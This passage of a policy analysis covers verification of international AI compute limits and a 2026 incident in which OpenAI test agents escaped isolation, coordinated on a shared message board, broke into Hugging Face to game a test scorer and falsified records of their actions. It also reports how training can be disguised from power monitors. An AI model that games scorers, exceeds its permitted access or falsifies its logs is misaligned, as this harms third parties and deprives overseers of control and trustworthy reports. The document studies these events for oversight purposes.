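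The Commission pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office requests but otherwise covers only their expenses, so they need other employers. A professor's salary does not usually depend on whether governments worry about AI, but the head of a policy lab has to persuade donors that the lab's subject is important. Repeated warnings from the panel about loss of control would make that easier. A lab head on the panel therefore has a stake in its conclusions, though this is not evidence that they would distort their advice.

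### Do the labs narrow the agenda?

Critics of the field's donors complained in 2023 that the focus on extreme risks drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Pajot (2024) raises a similar concern in a study published by Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations. The study describes how competing stories about AI serve different ends, including "diverting regulators' attention to long-term risks". If policy labs spread such stories, they could help the companies they want to restrain, since regulators focused on future catastrophes have less time for current discrimination or privacy cases.

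European texts give this view some support. Large-scale discrimination was dropped from the Code's list of named risks, while loss of control stayed. The European Commission's call for panel members named eight areas of expertise. Two deal entirely with cyberattacks and the security of developers, and another with dangers such as deception, self-replication and loss of control. Discrimination appears as one item in a list of misuse risks. Experts recruited in these areas will tend to look for the risks they know.

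But the Act reserves its special duties for models with unusually powerful capabilities, which directs attention to severe risks whatever the labs advise. Other parts of the law deal with discrimination, for instance when employers use AI to choose staff. A shorter list of risks also means less work for the companies that sign the Code, so they, like the labs, had a reason to welcome it. Pajot's point about diversion is hard to reconcile with the labs' requests for outside testing, incident reports and the power to withdraw models, all of which burden companies now.

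David's plans for the Paris summit were broader than the criticism suggests. He wanted to inform decision-makers about present and emerging risks and about ethical questions. His lab has since concentrated on security and control, which is reasonable for a small organisation. The AI Office can correct for this by consulting other specialists, including the Advisory Forum's 174 members. But Forum members cannot issue a qualified alert. If most of the scientific panel comes from the study of extreme risks, a discrimination expert on the panel with a serious warning about a model will still need votes from 30 other members to issue an alert.

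## Research on verifying international AI agreements, 2024 to 2026

The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and take a model off the European market, but nobody has such powers over both the United States and China. If the two governments agreed to limit their most capable AI, neither would probably keep to the limit unless it could check on the other. Baker and colleagues, the RAND group that surveyed ways to check such agreements, observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from stricter rules for fear of falling behind.

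Verification has since become its own research subject. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) count three major surveys of it, all from 2024 and 2025, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Researchers in the field want to know what an outsider can detect, as did the seismologists who worked on a nuclear test ban, and most have chosen to measure computation.

### Why computation

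Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. These chips are hard to hide and have few other uses. That makes them easier for an agreement to limit than data or algorithms, which take up little physical space, or electricity, which has many other uses. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computation as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find large data centres, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and anyone with access to the chips can count them.

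The chips also come from very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore record new chips at a handful of factories.

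Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch's search for data centres, which was limited to large sites, had identified the locations of only 15% of the chips.

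### Estimating a training run

Outsiders can estimate how much computation a model took from its size and the amount of text its developer used. Developers divide the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in about six operations, two to predict the next token and four to work out the correction. This gives a simple formula:

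training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but stays well below the 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. Its developer would have to train it on fewer than 4.2 trillion tokens to stay under the EU threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

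Regulators use a threshold to decide which models to examine, and a model that crosses it is not necessarily dangerous. The right level changes as developers learn to do more with less computation. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty provides for a review at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. A national regulator might be able to revise a threshold that often, but the members of a treaty probably could not if every change needed unanimous consent.

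### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues assume that countries would first declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to check whether the declared work was described accurately and followed the rules, whether the same data centres were used for anything else, and whether there were any undeclared data centres. A violator would choose the method that inspectors were least likely to detect. For example, if inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing secret work at a known site but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden one, the violator would build a hidden site.

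The RAND paper describes six layers of verification, and verifiers could in principle answer all of these questions using any one of them. The paper is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and RAND released it as a working paper before formal peer review.

| Layer | What inspectors learn from | Who or what observes | What stays secret | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of the code and data a chip has run | The chip itself | Model weights, code and data | Versions on sale, but not secure enough |
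| Network taps | Data passing between chips or out of the site | Devices both sides have examined | The content of the data | Simple versions could fit existing sites; the strongest need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | Meters that inspectors trust | Model weights and code | Could fit existing sites; analysis unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of violations | Employees | Anything outside an agreed list of subjects | Could start soon |
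| Interviews | Answers and contradictions | Inspectors | Anything outside an agreed list of questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, computer break-ins | Spy agencies | The agencies' own sources | Already in use |

The layers are meant to back each other up. If three of them each missed 30% of violations, and their failures were independent, 2.7% would escape all three. But real failures are likely to be linked. For example, a state that chose loyal staff for a secret project and watched them closely would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

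### Security features in chips

The first layer relies on two features that some chips already have. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets a program work on data that the computer's owner cannot read. With both, a chip could sign a certificate stating that it had trained a specific model with specific code and data, and inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model. They could also run a safety test on the model and receive only the result. Britain's AI institute has tried such confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

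This layer would give inspectors the most direct view of what a chip has done. But they would have to trust the chip, which a company in the rival country may have designed or made. The record so far is discouraging. According to Intel, 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these features came to light in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

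### Network taps

Separate devices avoid part of this problem because their designers can put security before speed and both governments can take some of the devices apart. In RAND's second layer, such devices record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. However, manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment next to the chips for the devices to monitor all the traffic between individual chips.

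Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world instead. Their Secure Gateway Device would work as follows:

1. The device calculates a hash of the data that passes through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original.
2. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so the operator can check that no company secrets leave with them.
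3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the work and report whether it matches the declaration.

Inspectors need to check relatively few records. If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of including at least one false record, however much data the site handles.

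The device cannot stop secret training inside the data centre. It is meant to keep the operator from getting the results out through the monitored cables, so inspectors must also make sure there are no other connections. Nobody has built one yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to require a few months' work by a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. That estimate leaves out the secure facility and the methods for repeating computations exactly, which are separate research problems.

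### Power measurements

Most of the test results from 2026 concern RAND's third layer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open language models, or did other work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to it. Training is recognisable mainly by regular, brief dips in power, which occur when the chip pauses its heavy calculations to update the model's parameters.

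They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, and tested each disguise on a detector that had learned from the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. In an earlier study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, which used readings from the chips' own counters, detection fell to 43% for the hardest disguise. An operator could falsify such readings because they pass through its software.

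Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work so that it would flag anything unfamiliar, because a detector trained on known disguises may miss new ones. It caught all 188 episodes of AI training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate, 25,000 chips with one detector each would produce about 2,800 false alarms an hour.

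This method also depends on a good initial recording of permitted work, made on the operator's own chips. An incomplete recording usually causes constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But if the operator contaminates the recording, the detector may miss training without any sign that it has failed. Inspectors can run known training to see whether the detector raises an alarm, but this does not expose every kind of contamination. The model in the test had 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 400 billion in the example above.

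A single meter for a whole site would be much easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, checking a site every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day they still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

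These figures come from simulated power data, and other machinery whose power use follows a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. A compute threshold also requires measuring how much training took place, which is harder than detecting it. The same three researchers found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone set only a loose limit on hidden computation, though additional checks tighten that limit greatly. RAND's third layer already combines sensors with one such check, in which inspectors repeat random parts of the declared training on secured computers and see whether the results roughly match.

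### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The last three layers need no new hardware and rely on how hard it is to get many people to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the technical report on GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts do not include everyone who built or maintained the data centres.

Under a formal whistleblower programme, employees could see part of what their employer had declared, so that they could recognise false statements. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to keep potential whistleblowers away from inspectors. Interviews could expose a lie even if nobody intended to reveal it, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them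 because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without the other side's consent. In the nuclear field, the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. Other countries cannot easily check an intelligence agency's claims, but they could reasonably expect the United States and China to watch each other closely.

It is hard to say how reliable any of these layers would be. A violator could involve only a small, carefully chosen group, and a small group would be enough if AI did more of the engineering. Even so, these layers would strengthen the technical checks, because tampering with chips or meters also requires people who might reveal it.

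### How small a site must inspectors find?

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the operator gets 40% of that in practice. In one day the chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A site with 25,000 such chips would take 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The last column of the table shows how long the same sites would take if better methods produced an equally capable model with a third of the computation.

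| Chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time after efficiency triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 25 megawatts | 116 days | 39 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 289 days | 96 days |
| 2,500 | 2.5 megawatts | 3.2 years | 386 days |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites should therefore find the site with 25,000 chips but might miss the one with 2,500. Missing the smaller site matters less as long as it needs more than three years to finish its model, because the model would be out of date by then.

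That safety margin can disappear quickly. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, as estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest, efficiency triples in just under a year. An operator with 2,500 chips who waited for this improvement and then trained for 386 days would finish after about two years, well before one who started immediately with the old methods. To enforce a limit for more than a year or two, inspectors must therefore be able to find sites with a few thousand chips, and small sites that work together.

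Satellites are not enough to find hidden chips, so inspectors would have to account for the chips themselves very accurately. If they lost track of 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the missing 202,000 would fill eight sites with 25,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. They found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known sites. Tracking every new chip from the factory would make the problem smaller each year, because inspectors would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement.

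American export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways to check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. Visiting data centres is an established but invasive method. A newer, less intrusive method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The paper suggests that countries could later use the methods that work to monitor wider agreements on AI.

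### Can a limit on computation last?

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to supervise the newest models while governments prepare for many others to build similar ones. If hospitals and power companies needed two years to protect themselves against a new kind of AI-assisted attack, a limit that held for two years would be useful. But critics can argue that rising efficiency makes verification pointless. If the required computation fell tenfold in those two years, 2,500 chips could do by the end what had taken 25,000 at the start. The case for verification therefore depends on whether defences improve faster than the size of a dangerous site shrinks.

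Governments could also slow efficiency gains by restricting research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check compliance, for example by searching AI models' prompts and outputs for signs of banned research. Many companies already run similar checks for other banned uses, so adding one more would be easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the checks covered everything would be much harder. How well some of the proposed checks work also depends on how many of the world's chips inspectors can monitor, so governments that restricted research would still have to search for hidden sites.

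### Training and computation after the main run

The formula above covers only the main training run. Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, which can make it considerably more capable. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should include this later training.

Counting all training together solves part of the problem. A model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations in its main run and 3 × 10²⁴ afterwards would then exceed a threshold of 10²⁵. The experiments with current probes are also encouraging, because the training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was further training of existing models. But if one company publishes a model's weights and another trains it further, each may stay below the threshold, and a treaty would have to specify who adds up the total.

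Computation spent running a model after training is even harder to include. A model can often solve more difficult problems by generating more intermediate text first. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens from the 400-billion-parameter model take 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of 10²⁶. No threshold meant for training would cover a single use like this, even if the answer was dangerous.

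Baker and colleagues reply that their layers cover large-scale use as well as training. An agreement could require safety tests before a developer runs millions of copies of a model, and inspectors could use chip records or network taps to check compliance. They concede that small-scale use could also be dangerous, and think only the chip features and network taps might be precise enough to check such use of a frontier model. Dealing with a thief who has a copied model and a few chips would mostly be a job for security and the police.

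### Company secrets and the abuse of checks

Meters and network taps could expose trade secrets to foreign inspectors and could also hide spying equipment. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, openly published designs, physically limit what the devices can transmit, and take apart a random sample of them.

Human inspectors can also learn secrets through their questions, because each follow-up test teaches them more about how a model works. A fixed program that reports only "pass" or "fail" reveals much less, but it may miss a kind of cheating that its designers did not foresee. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might one day do the inspections, because they could adapt their tests and the two sides could erase the agents' memory afterward. Both governments would first have to trust the agents.

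Some proposed controls would go beyond checking compliance by making chips stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue. This would make hidden data centres useless, but whoever grants permission could also shut down chips used by another country's hospitals or researchers, along with those used for banned training. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger, but an agreement that only monitors chips would avoid it.

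### How long it would take to prepare

Some of these checks could take years to prepare. Precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of devices. Outside experts would first have to attack the designs to find their flaws. Baker and colleagues found little work under way on most of the problems they listed, apart from $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for devices that monitor or control AI chips, and some further funding announced in 2025.

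An agreement could begin with methods that are ready, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews and inspections, and add technical checks later. Governments that signed such an agreement would have to accept more uncertainty in the early years, when technical checks could not yet expose a violation that people had kept secret. Rival governments could also develop the equipment for these checks together. Bucknall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union took measurements at each other's nuclear test sites.

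The most visible users of RAND's work so far are other researchers. Gabriel Kulp, one of its authors, co-wrote the first experiment with a current probe, and Mauricio Baker, its lead author, helped simulate the power use of whole data centres. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to address two of the questions in RAND's framework. In the steps of influence, these count as further products, and they do not show that a government has used the research. The British trial of confidential testing began before RAND published its paper, so the trial cannot be an effect of the paper.

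Both sets of current measurements came from one H200 that Amodo Design, a private company, made available to researchers. A test in a working data centre would need an owner willing to let outsiders install meters and to run disguised training for them to detect.

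## Agent incidents, calls to slow down and official talks in 2026

Before the summer of 2026, people who warned governments about loss of control had to rely mostly on laboratory experiments and theory. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills. About ten weeks later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

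### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Its designers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, so OpenAI unintentionally gave many agents tasks they could not complete. Some agents looked for ways to cheat. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

In a 29 July update to its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how its models had behaved. METR tests how much AI agents can do on their own, and Redwood studies ways to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI had requested the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood published it on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*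 (2026), the same day OpenAI published its own report.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that was not yet public.

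They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. The attack was unnecessary because the agents had already found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer.

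Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But they did try to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small, easily spotted falsifications.

### What outsiders could establish

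OpenAI could have counted the agents and explained their motives without help, but readers could not have known whether it had picked the mildest transcripts. A company under suspicion benefits if people believe its agents were only trying to pass a test.

The investigators could partly rule this out. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, including some duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. If a tenth of the messages had come from missing agents, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included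 some.

The investigation had other limits. The investigators could not run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The three of them also had far too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had considered future access when editing the report, since a harsh one might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

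The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. On these questions the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account, though the company's report was unflattering. OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. The investigators did not check these claims.

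### Who should investigate the next one

Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu news agency. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

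Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in Fortune that the public knew about the OpenAI and Anthropic cases only because the companies chose to reveal them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They called for a federal body that could compel companies to produce documents and testify. A reader of the report on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

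The biggest weakness of METR's investigation is that a company with more to hide could have refused it. Making such investigations compulsory would fix this, but it might also make companies more guarded. OpenAI gave the investigators more data each time they found a gap, while a company expecting a penalty might have had its lawyers answer instead.

On 28 July METR published a post with its own proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resemble questions in the post. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR's ideas thus shaped what OpenAI allowed outsiders to examine, though the dates suggest that METR was already negotiating when it wrote the post. OpenAI did not grant some of what METR wanted, such as the ability to run the models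 and study their training data.

The findings then drew attention in the Senate. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, would address senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, who had both signed statements from the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. On 30 September METR published written testimony to the Senate by its president, Chris Painter. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley had meanwhile sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack. No federal law had followed, and IAPP considered a safety law unlikely before the November elections.

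### How much control did OpenAI lose?

Apollo Research, the model evaluator, had proposed a vocabulary for such cases eight months before the attack. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 12 concrete scenarios of loss of control. They compared these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) summarises the three resulting degrees:

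- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic damage at which American agencies treat an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

On this scale, the attack on Hugging Face was a deviation. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems over the following days. The scale works less well for lasting harm that kills nobody. An AI system that permanently took over a small country's banks would be impossible to stop, but the harm would be far from the most severe possible. Stix and colleagues also left out the gradual loss of human influence, which they considered too uncertain to place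 on the scale.

Existing definitions give different answers about the July attack, as the last column of this table shows:

| Source | What counts as loss of control | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Among other things, an AI breaks its operators' rules or acts beyond the scope they intended | Probably |
| RAND report on emergency preparedness | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Doubtful |
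| Singapore Consensus | AI operates outside human control, with no clear way to regain it | No |
| Shanghai statement of 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control and poses catastrophic and existential risks | No |

Under the Senate bill, officials might have to deal with such events every month, while under the Shanghai definition they might wait for a warning that comes too late. Defining separate degrees of loss of control avoids this choice because a government can attach a different duty to each. For example, it could require a written report for a deviation and an emergency plan for a bounded loss of control.

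Stix and colleagues also make the bolder prediction that competition will push companies and armies to give capable systems ever more access, until a single malfunction could start a disaster. They think a disaster would eventually follow unless safeguards held indefinitely, because no complex technology has ever been free of malfunctions.

This depends on how fast safeguards improve. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% a year, the chance over a century would be 63%. If better safeguards halved the annual chance every year, the total chance would never exceed 2%. The playbook gives no such estimates, so it supports the advice to limit agents' access better than it supports the prediction. The July attack illustrates the advice, because the agents could communicate only through an internal service they all had access to.

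### A review of the experiments

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control. The review assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Three authors rated each point separately as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and the majority decided.

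A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautionary ratings made a property "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on what the study had found, and mostly reasonable ratings made it "highly" so. The authors then combined the studies of each property:

| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, though models may only have been imitating patterns in artificial situations |
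| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree; the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies with opposite results |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The best study found evidence against it |

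Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the event is. They explicitly reject reading it as "unlikely", though an official could easily make that mistake. They also note that some evidence may never become strong, because no responsible researcher would release a dangerous model to test whether it could survive on the open internet.

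The verdict of "weakly plausible" is credible partly because three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and would have found an alarming result more useful. The authors also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking findings, and still reached this verdict. But they rated each property separately and did not examine how several might work together in the same system.

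The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. The attack would have added most to the evidence of reward hacking. Uuk and colleagues found no confirmation that reward hacking arises under natural conditions, but in this attack agents trying to game a score broke into a real company. The conditions were still unusual, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The attack provides much less evidence about self-preservation or replication. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also barred them from examining whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

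### Calls to slow down

On 4 September three state lawmakers, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading AI companies to agree on a safety pact. They called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Eight days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this commitment and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay.

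The first step goes further than METR's visit to OpenAI, because evaluators already inside a company might notice a problem before an attack. The second is harder for companies to take without government help. Competitors that agree to delay products may break competition law, and each would worry that the others were training in secret. Governments could authorise such an agreement but would also need ways to check that companies were complying, and many of the technical methods researchers have proposed are not ready.

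In a September paper, more than 20 researchers cited tentative extrapolations that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting months, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. If AI systems did much of the work of improving AI, governments would have less time to react to each new model. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks, the Associated Press reported. Few diplomats could match their expertise, but both ran companies that any restriction would affect.

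Policy labs had worked on many of the same ideas for years, and METR's investigation is a precedent for evaluators inside companies. But no known public draft or acknowledgement shows that a policy lab contributed to Amodei's essay or prepared the Security Council briefing.

### The case against a slowdown

President Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI development, though he said the authorities could step in if necessary, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He also did not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel* from the American public broadcaster Voice of America.

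Competition with China is the strongest argument against a pause. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told a panel that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Chinese developers could use an American pause to do so, which is a good reason for the United States not to pause alone. The argument is weaker against a pause by both countries, provided each could verify that the other was complying.

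Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to the news site ETV Bharat. Companies that know their own models can respond faster than a treaty would, although OpenAI knew its models and still missed the warning signs.

Opponents of a slowdown can also blame the July attack on poor isolation, which better security would fix without slowing anyone down. OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had also failed weakens this argument, since better isolation does not change what agents try to do. A slowdown would also delay useful products, and smaller companies might suspect the market leaders of supporting it to preserve their position.

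### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported.

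An external auditor could do some of what METR did at OpenAI, but the companies can withdraw from the accord. It also sets no limit on the pace of development, so Trump could sign it while still opposing a slowdown, and the companies could point to a commitment that required little of them. Policy labs have long recommended outside audits, but there is no known public record of one helping to draft the accord.

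### How Washington and Beijing came to talk

The US and Chinese governments had discussed AI before. Their first talks on the subject, held in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement. Biden and Xi reached their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons six months later.

Under Trump, AI returned to the US-China agenda through trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade-consultation mechanism during that September's talks. Before the leaders met, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks. Arab48 reports that the risks he named included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. His remarks are the clearest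 public link between the summer's incidents and the diplomacy, although he did not say that the Hugging Face attack had caused the talks.

On 25 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts. They are almost the same, but the next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

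The difference in terms matters little as long as both sides mean the same technology. It could cause trouble if one side later argued that it had nothing to report because an ordinary agent was not "super intelligence".

### What would trigger a warning

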